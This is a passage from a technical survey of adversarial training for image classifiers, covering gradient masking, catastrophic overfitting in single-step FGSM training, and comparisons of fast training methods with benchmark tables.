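| Method | Share of the cube it can land in | Average drop in margin, as a share of the largest possible |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform draw | 100% | 0% |
| FGSM-RS | about 10^−334 | 86% |
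| FGSM | one point | 100% |

Only the second kind of coverage can show whether a property holds for every perturbation, because that depends on the worst point. The first kind is infeasible anyway with 784 inputs. Halving each coordinate's range divides the cube into 2^784 smaller cubes, and a million random draws land in at most a million of them.

In the one-input network, FGSM-RS can end anywhere in 62.5% of the interval but rarely finds the violation. PGD from d = 0 tests only four different points, including the worst one.

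On image classifiers, too, a single PGD run seems to try little of the perturbation space, though runs from different starts can reach much of it. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starts around each of several images. The end points were about as far apart as random points of the cube, but their losses were very similar. Some of the perturbations they found pointed against the gradient at the original image, a direction FGSM would never choose. One run therefore misses almost all the local maxima but finds about as high a loss as the other runs. The experiment can't rule out an isolated, much higher maximum that no run reached. Testing for one requires exact search, which a later section compares with PGD.

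### Gradient masking

Both kinds of coverage fail when the network still has violations but its gradients do not lead an attack to them. Researchers call this gradient masking.

One cause is a gradient that rounds to zero. The sign step ignores the gradient's length, so even a slope of 10^−30 is enough, but a slope of exactly zero gives no direction. Multiplying the one-input network's margin by 1,000 changes none of its decisions, but it makes the slope of the cross-entropy loss at d = 0 too small for 64-bit arithmetic to represent, so FGSM and PGD both stay there. Croce and Hein found a CIFAR-10 classifier whose loss gradient was zero in almost every coordinate for this reason, and dividing its scores by a constant made PGD work much better. They also propose a loss that divides the margin by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores, which makes the scale of the scores irrelevant.

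A gradient can also be large and point the wrong way. Tramèr and colleagues studied an Inception v3 network for ImageNet photographs that Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio had earlier trained on single-step attacks. They compared its error rate with that of an ordinary Inception v3, using attacks that push the image towards the class the network considers least likely:

| Attack (ε = 16/256) | Ordinary network | Network trained on single-step attacks |
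|---|---|---|
| One gradient step | 69.6% | 26.6% |
| Random step, then gradient step | 80.0% | 64.8% |
| Two gradient steps | 86.3% | 58.3% |

On the second network, a random first step worked better than a gradient step. Tramèr and colleagues attribute this to sharp curvature very close to the original image, which hides the direction in which the loss rises farther away. The gradients were not too small, since their average length was 0.17, compared with 0.10 on the ordinary network.

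A small kink has the same effect in the one-input network. Adding 2 relu(d + 0.01) − 2 relu(d − 0.01) to the margin reverses its slope between −0.01 and 0.01 and raises the margin by 0.04 to the right of that range. The lowest margin is still negative, at −0.21. FGSM now moves to d = −1, where the margin is 2, and PGD with a step of 0.25 alternates between 0 and −0.25. The kink covers 1% of the interval and makes both attacks fail, though most random starts fall outside it.

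Designers can also cause masking by adding operations without a usable derivative, or randomness that makes each gradient unreliable. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on masked gradients. They broke six of these completely and one partially. They list five warning signs:

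- A single-step attack succeeds more often than an iterative one.
- Attacks without access to the gradients beat attacks that have it.
- Random sampling finds violations where gradient attacks find none.
- A larger ε doesn't make the attack more successful.
- Some images withstand an attack that may change them without limit.

*Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) reports an example of the last sign in its tests of networks that read ballots. With ε = 255/255, an attack may replace the image with any other, so accuracy should fall to zero. One iterative attack still left a 20-layer network with 16% accuracy.

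To check for the second sign, *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) uses SPSA, an attack that estimates the gradient from the loss at randomly shifted points. SPSA was weaker than PGD on nearly all the models, and the paper takes this as confirmation that those models have no masking. It did expose masking in one type of model. If SPSA succeeds where PGD fails, that is strong evidence of masking, but if SPSA also fails, that is weaker evidence against it, because an estimate from 16 or 32 samples can also miss a violation.

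## Does poor coverage explain why single-step training collapses?

Training on FGSM examples takes far less computation than training on PGD examples, but the network may gain robustness for many epochs (passes over the training images) and then lose nearly all of its robustness to PGD within a single epoch. It still classifies most FGSM examples correctly. Wong and colleagues named this collapse catastrophic overfitting.

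Andriushchenko and Flammarion recorded a typical case with an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 and ε = 8/255. Around epoch 23, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM rose from 43.5% to 86.7%. Until then, FGSM had been a good substitute for PGD, and the average loss under PGD was never more than 5% higher than under FGSM.

In catastrophic overfitting, a network overfits to one attack and loses its robustness even on its training images, whereas in ordinary overfitting it does worse only on new images. The failure doesn't appear in the training logs because the training algorithm computes only FGSM losses. Wong and colleagues therefore ran a five-step PGD attack on one batch of training images at the end of each epoch and stopped training when accuracy suddenly dropped. Stopping early saves the robustness gained so far but cuts training short.

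### The coverage hypothesis

Wong and colleagues trained the same kind of network on CIFAR-10, again with ε = 8/255, varying the attack's starting point and step size. The third column follows from each attack's rules, ignoring the clipping that keeps pixel values valid.

| Starting point | Step | Size of the change in each coordinate | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 8/255 | ε | 0.00% |
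| Perturbation from the previous batch | 8/255 | 0 or ε | 42.37% |
| Uniformly random | 8/255 | 0 to ε | 44.01% |
| Uniformly random | 10/255 | 0.25ε to ε | 46.06% |
| Uniformly random | 16/255 | ε | 0.00% |

A step of 16/255 is 2ε, enough to cross the whole range, so every coordinate ends at −ε or ε wherever it starts. Both runs that collapsed therefore trained only on corners of the cube. Wong and colleagues concluded that adversarial examples "need to span the entire threat model", meaning the whole perturbation set. They argued that otherwise the network becomes robust only at the few values it trains on.

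They also ran PGD on a collapsed network and found that its perturbations often lay between zero and the edge of the cube. On a robust network, most were near the edge. An experiment on MNIST supported the same conclusion. Ten runs of training with R+FGSM, which changes each coordinate by −ε, 0 or ε, averaged 34.6% accuracy under PGD, with a standard deviation of 36 points. A uniform random start raised the average to 72.9%. A uniform start with a full-size step raised it to 86.2%, with a standard deviation of less than one point.

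The second row of the table doesn't fit the hypothesis so well. If the perturbation starts at zero in the first batch, steps of size ε can only produce −ε, 0 or ε, apart from the effect of pixel clipping. That training run included hardly any values in between, yet it was almost as successful as the run with a random start and the same step size.

The 46.06% in the fourth row also depends on how long training lasts. Wong and colleagues trained for 30 epochs with a learning rate that rose and then fell. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli trained for 200 epochs with a different schedule, and at ε = 8/255 their training collapsed with any step longer than ε.

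### Training on corners only

Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested whether a network needs training examples from inside the cube. They ran ten steps of PGD as usual, then moved every coordinate of the resulting perturbation to −ε or ε and trained on that corner. This training should have failed if interior examples were necessary, but it reached 50.64% accuracy under PGD, compared with 50.48% for ordinary PGD training. The figures are averages over five runs, with standard deviations of about 0.2 points.

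This result shows that the training examples themselves don't have to span the perturbation set. The search may still need gradients from inside the cube, because PGD computed them there on its way to each corner. Andriushchenko and Flammarion conclude that the important difference between PGD and FGSM is that PGD searches repeatedly for a corner where the loss is high enough.

Some networks, such as the one-input example, have violations but none at a corner. The experiment suggests that training with a good search rarely produces such networks.

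The timing of the collapse is another problem for the coverage hypothesis. FGSM tries one corner per image in every epoch, yet robustness to PGD rises to 40% by epoch 22 before collapsing. Since coverage stays the same, something else must change around epoch 23.

### Shorter perturbations

Andriushchenko and Flammarion propose that a random start helps mainly because it makes the perturbation shorter. For a uniform start and a step α between 0 and 2ε, they show that the average squared change in each coordinate is

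−α³/(6ε) + α²/2 + ε²/3.

The expected Euclidean length of the perturbation is at most √n times the square root of this value, where n is the number of inputs. For images, the expected length is nearly equal to this bound. Plain FGSM always changes each coordinate by ε. With ε = 8/255, the formula gives a typical change per coordinate of 6.5/255 for a step of ε, 7.1/255 for 1.25ε and 8/255 for 2ε.

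A perturbation's length matters because FGSM relies on a linear approximation of the loss, and for a smooth function the error of that approximation grows roughly with the square of the length. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found the same tendency in ReLU networks, which are not smooth. The approximation improved as they set more coordinates of the perturbation to zero while keeping the largest change at ε.

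This account fits the whole CIFAR-10 table, since the two runs that collapsed used the longest perturbations. It also explains the result of starting from the previous batch. If the gradient signs in successive batches are unrelated, a third of the coordinates end at zero, which gives a typical change of 6.5/255. A random start with the same step gives exactly the same value, and the two accuracies differ by less than two points.

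To test the idea, Andriushchenko and Flammarion removed the randomness and shortened the FGSM step to 7/255, close to the typical change in FGSM-RS with a step of 10/255:

| Training attack, with early stopping | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|
| FGSM, step 8/255 | 36.35% |
| FGSM, step 7/255 | 45.35% |
| FGSM-RS, step 10/255 | 45.60% |

The near tie shows that a network can reach this level of robustness without random starts. It is weaker evidence about what prevents a collapse, because all three runs used early stopping. FGSM with a step of 7/255 is identical to plain FGSM training with ε = 7/255, and in the paper's experiments plain FGSM without early stopping worked only up to 6/255. FGSM-RS reached 45.10% at ε = 8/255 without early stopping.

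A fairer comparison is how long the perturbations can get before training collapses. The table shows the formula's results for the largest ε that worked in two studies. The results for the version without clipping are based on the assumption that the gradient's sign is unrelated to the random start.

| Study and training attack | Largest ε without a collapse | Typical change per coordinate |
|---|---|---|
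| Andriushchenko and Flammarion, FGSM | 6/255 | 6.0/255 |
| Andriushchenko and Flammarion, FGSM-RS, step 1.25ε | 9/255 | 8.0/255 |
| Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli, FGSM | 5/255 | 5.0/255 |
| Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli, FGSM-RS, step ε | 8/255 | 6.5/255 |
| Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli, FGSM-RS, step ε, no clipping | 11/255 | 12.7/255 |

Shortening the step can prevent a collapse, but random starts must have some further benefit, because they allowed longer perturbations in both studies. If length alone decided the outcome, the methods in each study would fail at about the same length. Leaving out the clipping, so that some training points fall outside the perturbation set, allowed even longer perturbations and, at ε = 8/255, raised accuracy under PGD from 43.57% to 47.56%.

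The MNIST experiment supports this conclusion. R+FGSM sets about half of the perturbation's coordinates to zero, so its typical change is 0.71ε. This is smaller than the 0.82ε of FGSM-RS, yet R+FGSM was far less reliable.

Neither coverage nor length predicts one result on ImageNet. With ε = 6/255, Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that FGSM-RS collapsed after about three epochs and ended with 0.1% accuracy under PGD, while plain FGSM ended with 20.6%. They could not repeat the experiment over several random seeds, so the difference may be due to chance.

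### Gradient alignment

FGSM finds the worst perturbation if the gradient is the same everywhere in the cube. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measure how nearly this holds with gradient alignment, the average cosine between the loss gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point of the cube around it. It is 1 if the loss is linear in the cube and close to 0 if the gradients are unrelated.

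In the one-input network, the cosine can only be 1 or −1. The slope has the same sign as the slope at d = 0 over 75% of the interval and the opposite sign over the other 25%, so the alignment is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5.

When the residual network collapsed, its alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within an epoch, and the FGSM and PGD perturbations stopped pointing in similar directions. At the start of training, the alignment had been 0.85. Andriushchenko and Flammarion prove that it is at least 0.5 for a one-layer convolutional network with random weights, in the limit of many filters and image patches. This high initial alignment helps explain why FGSM training works at first.

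They then looked for the cause in a network small enough to inspect. It had a single convolutional layer with four filters, each computing a weighted sum over every small patch of the image. Training with ε = 10/255 collapsed around epoch 6. By then one filter had come to resemble a Laplace filter, an edge detector that amplifies noise. Its ReLUs were mostly off on an ordinary image, but adding a little random noise switched nearly half of them on.

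That is enough to destroy the alignment. For a single filter whose patches all have equal weight, the cosine is the number of patches where the ReLU is on both with and without noise, divided by the square root of the product of the number on with noise and the number on without it. If 2 patches are on without noise, and those 2 plus 48 others are on with it, the cosine is 2/√(2 × 50) = 0.2. When Andriushchenko and Flammarion set the weights of the noisy filter to zero, the network's alignment rose from 0.08 to 0.71. In deep networks, they could not find individual filters responsible for the collapse.

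A sudden drop in gradient alignment in the same epoch as the collapse could be a cause or a symptom. More frequent measurements suggest that the gradients change first. In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) tracked the cosine between the direction of the training attack and that of PGD. It fell from 0.79 to 0.32 over 200 to 300 batches before accuracy under PGD dropped. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's experiments, GradAlign, a penalty that keeps the alignment high, also prevented the collapse. This is stronger evidence than timing alone that the loss of alignment plays a causal role.

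Alignment also determines how much coverage an attack needs. While it is close to 1, one gradient is enough to find a corner where the loss is near its maximum, so trying other points adds little. Once it is close to 0, the gradient at the image gives almost no information about the rest of the cube. This account does not explain why training makes the gradients so uneven.

### Violations between the image and the corner

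Kim, Lee and Lee (2021) propose a narrower version of the coverage hypothesis in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Single-step Adversarial Training*. FGSM training uses a corner of the perturbation space, but none of the points on the straight line from the image to that corner. They argue that this distorts the decision boundary, so that the network withstands the full perturbation but fails at a smaller one in the same direction. The one-input network shows this pattern, with a safe corner at d = 1 and a violation at d = 0.5.

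Several other studies found the same pattern. In the collapsed network of Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli, FGSM perturbations did the most damage at about 20% of their full length. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) plots a similarly distorted boundary. *Understanding and Increasing Efficiency of Frank-Wolfe Adversarial Training* (2020) reports that the distortion caused by a multi-step attack dropped as training collapsed. The drop was visible even with a two-step attack that fooled the network just 16% of the time.

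These results bring back part of the coverage hypothesis, because collapsed networks do have violations in places that FGSM training never samples. They don't show that missing those places caused the collapse. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli resumed training one epoch before a collapse and tested the network batch by batch:

| Batches after resuming | Accuracy under PGD | Effect of FGSM perturbations |
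|---|---|---|
| 0 to 140 | The network is robust | Long ones do more damage than short ones |
| 140 to 392 | Falls to zero | Long and short ones are almost equally ineffective |
| 392 to 784 | Stays at zero | Short ones do more damage than long ones |

Accuracy under PGD reached zero before short FGSM perturbations became effective. In this run, the violations on the line between the image and the corner were therefore a late symptom of the collapse. PGD must have found the earlier violations in other directions.

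Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli also trained a network with a single step of DeepFool, which estimates the distance to the decision boundary and sets the length of each perturbation to match. Training still collapsed, though more slowly. Accuracy under PGD started to fall around epoch 36 and reached zero around epoch 65. The attack's perturbations had become too short to fool the network. Long perturbations still did more damage than short ones, so the collapse had happened without a new boundary forming along the line.

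Collapse also depends on the training images. *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size* (2022) divided the CIFAR-10 training images into subsets by the length of their loss gradients and trained on each subset with FGSM-RS. As the step size increased, training collapsed first on the subsets with the longest gradients. Every subset used the same sampling rule, so a difference in the rule can't explain this order. The paper suggests that large steps may reduce the loss near the edge of the perturbation set while increasing it inside.

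### Fixed noise, fixed masks and other networks

If random starts help by covering more of the cube over time, it should matter whether each image gets a new start in every epoch. In *Bag of Tricks for FGSM Adversarial Training*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2022) gave each image one noise pattern and reused it throughout training. The network reached 45.2% accuracy under PGD, compared with 45.4% when they drew new noise each time.

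They tried the same with masks, which blank out some of an image's pixels before FGSM computes the gradient:

| Share of pixels masked | New mask each time | Same mask throughout |
|---|---|---|
| 20% or less | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 30% | 48.5% | 0.0% |
| 40% | 47.9% | 47.2% |
| 50% | 47.6% | 47.2% |

Fresh randomness is therefore not necessary, although the row for 30% suggests it can help when training is close to collapsing. Li and colleagues averaged three tests of each final network, so their results don't show how much the threshold would vary between training runs.

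The fixed-noise experiment is a limited test of the original hypothesis because different images still had different noise, and coordinates could still end anywhere between −ε and ε. Random flips and crops also added some variety. The experiment shows that training doesn't need new starting points for the same image, but only corner training tests whether values inside the cube are necessary.

Changes to the network give clearer evidence that poor coverage alone is not enough to cause the collapse. When Li and colleagues moved the first layer's filters across the image two pixels at a time instead of one, plain FGSM training reached 47.2%. Replacing ReLUs with smoother functions largely or entirely prevented the collapse. A compact vision transformer, which divides the image into separate patches, did not collapse even at ε = 16/255. FGSM computed one perturbation per image in all these runs,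 as it did in the runs that collapsed.

### Weight drift

Pan looks for the explanation in the network's weights. He trained an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM and ε = 8/255, and saved two sets of weights every 100 batches. One was the current weights and the other was an exponential moving average, which combines past weights and gives the most recent ones the most influence. Training collapsed between epochs 19 and 21 in all three runs. These are the results for the current weights at two successive checkpoints:

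| Measurement | Before the collapse | 100 batches later |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under ten-step PGD | 44% | 11% |
| Accuracy on unperturbed images | 73% | 80% |
| Cosine between the training attack and PGD | 0.82 | 0.00 |

The averaged weights kept 44% to 46% accuracy under PGD throughout this period. Pan then moved in a straight line from the averaged weights to the current ones and computed new FGSM examples at each point. For the six pairs saved after the collapse, the network lost 69% to 77% of its robustness along the way, while the training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level. He concludes that the weights drift in directions that barely change the training loss, so training does almost nothing to bring them back.

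The training loss can stay flat because it comes only from FGSM examples. PGD finds many more violations at the end of the same line, but they do not enter the loss. Coverage does fail during a collapse, in the sense that FGSM does not reach the points where the loss is high. Pan's result shows why that failure persists, but not that too few training points started it.

A multi-step attack doesn't necessarily reveal the failure. In another case of gradient masking, accuracy under a PGD attack with three small steps rose to 86% after the collapse, while ten-step PGD still broke the network.

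The loss may be less flat than the 7.5% change suggests. The training used label smoothing, which spreads 40% of the target probability evenly over all ten classes, so the cross-entropy loss can't fall below about 1.44. A network that gives every class the same probability has a loss of 2.30. If the measured loss includes the smoothing, a change of 7.5% is roughly a sixth of the range between these two values. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that the FGSM loss of their small convolutional network decreased when it collapsed, so the collapsed weights can have a lower training loss.

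The theory also fits plain FGSM training less well than the measurements suggest. Pan explains the stability of the averaged weights by assuming that the drift has no consistent direction and so largely cancels out in the average. He acknowledges that this assumption fails for plain FGSM, whose drift eventually pulls the average along. His proposed safeguard, resetting to the averaged weights, did not make plain FGSM training reliable. Something must therefore push the weights steadily in one direction, and a flat training loss doesn't explain what.

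The collapse is also more gradual than it appears from the overall accuracy. Of the validation images that the network initially classified robustly, 16% lost their robustness at least 100 batches before the median image did. These images had smaller margins before any perturbation. In a second training run, images lost their robustness in a similar order, with a rank correlation of 0.48.

### The backdoor account

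A backdoor is a hidden rule in a network, activated by a particular pattern called the trigger. An attacker can create one by adding the trigger to some training images. The network then behaves normally on ordinary images but gives the attacker's chosen answer when the trigger is present. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* that FGSM training can create something similar by accident.

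FGSM uses the correct label to compute the gradient, so its perturbation can contain information about that label. A network that learns to recognise this information can classify FGSM examples without becoming robust. In one CIFAR-100 result, for example, FGSM perturbations made test images easier to classify for an 18-layer network that had collapsed at ε = 16/255. The network correctly classified 39.4% of unperturbed images, 47.4% of FGSM examples and 0.0% of PGD examples.

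To test for triggers, Zhao and colleagues kept a running average of the gradient signs for each class and penalised perturbations that resembled their class average. With this penalty, FGSM-RS training on CIFAR-10 ended at 34.0% accuracy under ten-step PGD, compared with 0.0% without it. This supports the idea that patterns shared within a class contribute to the collapse, but the penalty could also stabilise the gradients in some other way. The penalty also depends on the weights through a sign function, whose slope is zero almost everywhere, so its effect depends on how the training code handles that slope.

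Another of their measurements is harder to reconcile with class-specific triggers. In a stable network, the gradient signs for different classes formed separate groups, but after the collapse the groups overlapped completely. A trigger has to differ between classes to be useful. Zhao and colleagues respond that the triggers are weak and make up only a small part of each perturbation.

They also tried a standard treatment for backdoors. When a network collapsed, they trained it for one epoch on unperturbed images, which contain no FGSM patterns. This removed what the network had learned from the attack and restored stable training, as the backdoor account predicts. But the attack itself stayed the same, and the collapse tended to return.

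The two 2026 accounts differ on where the damage is. Zhao and colleagues found that collapsed networks contain unusually large weights, and that penalising them prevents the collapse. Pan restored the 20% of weight blocks that had changed most to their pre-collapse values. Accuracy under PGD rose only from 4.3% to 13.3%, compared with 40.9% before the collapse, so the damage seems to be widespread. The experiments used different values of ε and different training attacks, so both findings could be correct.

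Zhao and colleagues attribute the collapse to the limited directions that a single gradient step can take, which is close to the original coverage hypothesis. Their own comparison gives this little support. Within each class, FGSM perturbations were less similar to one another than PGD perturbations were, but the network's predictions on the FGSM examples were more uniform. A shortcut that works for many different perturbations fits these results better than a shortage of directions does.

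## Which repairs make single-step training reliable?

Researchers have published more than twenty fast training methods, many of them designed to prevent catastrophic overfitting. Most still choose each perturbation with a single gradient step, but change the starting point, the step size, the loss or the weights. Some methods spread the training points more widely, and others help the single step reach a higher loss. Several do neither, including some of the most robust.

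### Changing the starting point

N-FGSM, which *Make Some Noise* (2022) introduced, starts from stronger noise than FGSM-RS and leaves out the clipping to the perturbation set. With its usual settings, the noise η is uniform between −2ε and 2ε in each coordinate, and the perturbation is

δ = η + ε · sign(gradient at x + η).

The method treats the noise as data augmentation, not as part of the attack, so a pixel value can change by up to 3ε. If the gradient's sign is unrelated to the noise, each coordinate's change has a 50% chance of falling outside the range from −ε to ε. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 coordinates, so practically every training example lies outside the perturbation set.

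N-FGSM therefore covers more perturbations, but most of the added ones lie outside the set that the network has to withstand. It also keeps the full strength of the gradient step. On a two-class linear network, it lowers the margin by an average of 100% of the largest possible drop, compared with 86% for FGSM-RS, because its step is not shortened and its noise averages to zero.

Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) point out in *SORA* that the success of N-FGSM is hard to explain by shorter perturbations. With ε = 8/255, its typical change per coordinate is 12.2/255, compared with 8/255 for plain FGSM. They attribute its success to the variety of the perturbations.

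To get a better starting point, FGSM-PGI stores the perturbation it found for each image and starts from there in the next epoch. Each image's search for a high loss therefore continues throughout training, using one gradient per epoch. The method also penalises differences between the network's outputs at the start and end of each step. Storing the perturbations takes a lot of memory. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 100,000 training images, Pan and Yao measured a peak of 18.6 GB, compared with 4.6 GB for FGSM-RS. A related method, FGSM-UAP, starts from a small number of perturbations shared between images and needs 4.6 GB.

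### Straightening the loss surface

GradAlign and ELLE keep the attack unchanged and train the network so that its loss is closer to linear, which makes a single step more effective.

GradAlign adds λ(1 − gradient alignment) to the loss, usually with λ = 0.2. The one-input network has an alignment of 0.5, so its penalty would be 0.1. Reducing this penalty requires differentiating a gradient, which is slow. On Tiny-ImageNet, GradAlign took 35,944 seconds, compared with 28,575 seconds for PGD training.

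ELLE avoids this by comparing loss values. It draws two random points from the cube and a third on the line between them, then penalises the squared difference between the loss at the third point and the value from linear interpolation between the first two. In the one-input network, the losses at d = 0 and d = 1 are 0.31 and 0.16, so interpolation gives 0.24 at d = 0.5. The actual loss there is 0.83, so the penalty is 0.35.

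Both methods test the loss in random directions, but the loss usually curves most in the directions an attack takes. Teymourian and colleagues argue that GradAlign therefore restricts the network more than necessary and lowers its accuracy on unperturbed images.

### Adjusting the step size

SORA, the method of Teymourian and colleagues, measures curvature along the attack's own step. Let g be the gradient at the start of the step, g′ the gradient at the end, and p the sign of g. The ratio

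r = (p · g′) / ‖g‖₁

compares the slope of the loss at the two ends. It is 1 if the loss is linear and negative if the step has gone past a maximum. For a quadratic loss, the best step size is α/(1 − r), where α is the size of the step already taken.

FGSM on the one-input network starts where the loss has a slope of 0.27 and ends at d = 1, where the slope is −0.59. These slopes give r = −2.2 and a better step size of 0.31. The shorter step raises the loss to 0.47 instead of lowering it, but it still doesn't reach the violation because the loss is not quadratic.

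SORA takes g′ from the backward pass that updates the weights, which adds almost no computation. It keeps a running average of r over the batches and sets the maximum step to 0.02/(1 − r) or 2ε, whichever is smaller. Each coordinate's step is a random value between zero and this maximum. With ε = 8/255, the maximum drops below 2ε only when the average r is below 0.68.

On CIFAR-10 this almost never happened, so SORA worked much like a noise-based method. Its accuracy under AutoAttack, a combination of four attacks, was 43.8%, compared with 44.0% for N-FGSM. The adaptive step mattered on PathMNIST, a data set of small images of colorectal tissue:

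| Version of SORA | Accuracy under PGD, PathMNIST |
|---|---|
| Complete | 45.6% |
| Without random step sizes | 45.4% |
| Without the adaptive maximum | 17.2% |

This comparison supports avoiding overly long steps more than it supports varying the perturbations, which Teymourian and colleagues consider crucial. All three versions started from random noise, so the comparison doesn't test training without any variety.

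### Penalising changes in the output

NuAT compares the network's scores for each original image with its scores for the perturbed version. The differences for one batch form a matrix with a row for each image and a column for each class. NuAT adds the matrix's nuclear norm, the sum of its singular values, to the loss. It also uses this term when choosing the perturbation, which changes the attack slightly. The term's main effect, though, is to keep the scores from changing when an image is perturbed.

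LIET removes label information during training. This fits the backdoor account, which blames such information for the collapse.

*Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* replaces the cross-entropy loss at the perturbed image with

L(f(x)) + (f(x + δ) − f(x)) · g + ¼ ‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖².

Here f is the list of class scores and g is the gradient of the loss with respect to these scores at the original image. The cross-entropy loss has a curvature of at most ½ in the scores, so this expression is never lower than the true loss at x + δ.

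The bound holds only for the perturbation the attack produces. In the one-input network, FGSM produces d = 1, where the loss is 0.16 and the bound is 0.25. The worst loss in the interval is 0.83, so the bound at FGSM's point doesn't limit the worst loss. The new loss can make a network smoother around the training points, but it doesn't improve the search.

The paper tested the replacement on CIFAR-10 with an 18-layer residual network and ε = 8/255:

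| Training attack | AutoAttack accuracy, usual loss | AutoAttack accuracy, quadratic bound |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM-RS | 43.34% | 38.48% |
| ELLE | 43.52% | 45.51% |
| N-FGSM | 45.17% | 47.00% |
| GradAlign | 45.75% | 47.33% |
| FGSM-PGI | 48.41% | 48.35% |
| PGD | 48.33% | 49.91% |

Most methods gained 1.5 to 2 points, and N-FGSM's training time rose from 0.58 to 0.70 hours. The paper attributes FGSM-RS's decline to its poor training examples, since smoothing the loss function around misleading examples may do harm. PGD, which searches better, also gained, so the new loss function seems to add to a good search rather than replace it.

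### Resetting the weights

Pan's method tries to reverse a training collapse once it starts. After each epoch, a guard tests the current weights with ten-step PGD on 1,000 validation images. If accuracy is more than 8 points below its best value so far, the guard replaces the weights with their running average. It can do this up to five times, with at least three epochs between resets.

The threshold came from earlier runs. In 600 epochs of healthy training, accuracy never fell more than 6.5 points below its best, while every collapse began with a drop of at least 9.6 points. The timing of the reset matters because collapsed weights gradually enter the weight average, making up about 17% of it after one epoch. In one run, a threshold of 8 points led to a final AutoAttack accuracy of 50.6%. With a threshold of 10, the reset came one epoch later and the run ended at 7.9%.

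The guard needs an average that stays robust, which plain FGSM training doesn't provide. Pan therefore combined the guard with a new base method that penalises output changes, using NuAT's nuclear norm for the whole batch and a squared difference for each image. On CIFAR-10, two of four runs without the guard collapsed to AutoAttack accuracies of about 7.5%. All four runs with the guard succeeded and averaged 50.45%, with a standard deviation of 0.20 points.

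The guard intervened in only one of those four runs, so there is little direct evidence that it works. Pan calculates that four runs without a collapse are compatible with a true collapse rate of up to 53%. A control experiment does support the reset itself. Resetting the weights at epoch 18, without testing for a collapse, rescued the same run and gave 49.99%.

On CIFAR-100, the guarded method reached 27.15%, compared with 26.90% for PGD with weight averaging. The guard never activated on this data set, so the result comes from the base method. Pan also changed the weights of the two penalties for this data set.

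### Robustness and training time

Fast methods are hard to compare across papers because the networks, schedules and data differ. Pan and Yao reimplemented more than twenty of these methods in the FastAT Benchmark and trained each one three times under the same conditions, without extra data. The table shows their CIFAR-10 results for an 18-layer residual network at ε = 8/255, and its second column gives each method's main effect on how training points are chosen.

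| Method | Main effect | AutoAttack accuracy | Standard deviation, points | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with weight averaging | Higher loss found | 50.49% | 0.15 | 7,027 s |
| NuAT | Neither | 50.10% | 0.18 | 2,937 s |
| LIET | Neither | 49.99% | 0.15 | 2,605 s |
| FGSM-PGI | Higher loss found | 49.89% | 0.08 | 2,647 s |
| GradAlign | Higher loss found, through a straighter surface | 47.99% | 0.62 | 5,612 s |
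| N-FGSM | Wider coverage | 47.77% | 0.41 | 1,941 s |
| PGD without weight averaging | Higher loss found | 44.33% | 0.08 | 6,954 s |
| FGSM-RS | Wider coverage | 43.09% | 5.33 | 1,902 s |
| ELLE | Higher loss found, through a straighter surface | 32.46% | 25.27 | 2,943 s |

Every fast method in the benchmark uses weight averaging, so PGD with weight averaging is the fair comparison. Averaging alone improves PGD by 6.2 points, and even N-FGSM appears to beat PGD when PGD is trained without it.

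When both use averaging, NuAT comes within 0.4 points of PGD and takes 42% as long to train. N-FGSM is 2.7 points behind PGD but takes 28% as long. Pan's guarded method almost matches PGD under the same protocol and takes 1.05 hours, a little over half as long as PGD.

The most robust fast methods don't rely on wider coverage. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of coverage, because FGSM-PGI also penalises output changes and the other methods differ in several ways. Pan also helped develop LIET and FGSM-UAP, but the experiments with the quadratic bound give a similar ranking. In those experiments, with the usual loss, FGSM-PGI reached 48.4%, NuAT 47.7%, GradAlign 45.8% and N-FGSM 45.2%.

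NuAT's ranking depends heavily on the data set. Its accuracy was 14.4% on CIFAR-100 and 10.2% on Tiny-ImageNet, while PGD with weight averaging reached 26.9% and 19.8%. LIET was more consistent, with 26.6% and 19.9%. An overly strong penalty is a likely cause of NuAT's low accuracy. Pan's base method also failed on both data sets until he reduced the weight of the nuclear norm, and Teymourian and colleagues got 22.1% from NuAT on CIFAR-100 after reducing the weight from 4 to 1.

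### How checkpoint selection hides a collapse

A low standard deviation in the benchmark doesn't mean training was stable. Pan and Yao kept the checkpoint with the highest accuracy under ten-step PGD on validation images, so a run that collapsed at epoch 20 could still be represented by earlier weights. Weight averaging also hides collapse. In 11 CIFAR-10 runs that collapsed, the averaged weights collapsed 6 to 24 epochs later in four runs and never collapsed in the other seven.

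The effect is clear in a comparison with the tests of Teymourian and colleagues, who used the same architecture, data set and ε. Their plain FGSM networks scored 0.0%, so they evidently tested weights from after the collapse. The table gives mean AutoAttack accuracy and standard deviation:

| Method | FastAT Benchmark | Tests by Teymourian and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 37.3% ± 0.3 | 0.0% ± 0.0 |
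| FGSM-RS | 43.1% ± 5.3 | 14.2% ± 20.0 |
| NuAT | 50.1% ± 0.2 | 18.6% ± 19.2 |
| N-FGSM | 47.8% ± 0.4 | 44.0% ± 0.3 |
| ELLE | 32.5% ± 25.3 | 40.3% ± 0.1 |

The training schedules also differed, so selection and averaging don't explain every gap. Still, the 37.3% for plain FGSM comes from stopping before training fails, so it is weak evidence about whether the full training run is reliable. N-FGSM does well in both columns, which is better evidence of stability.

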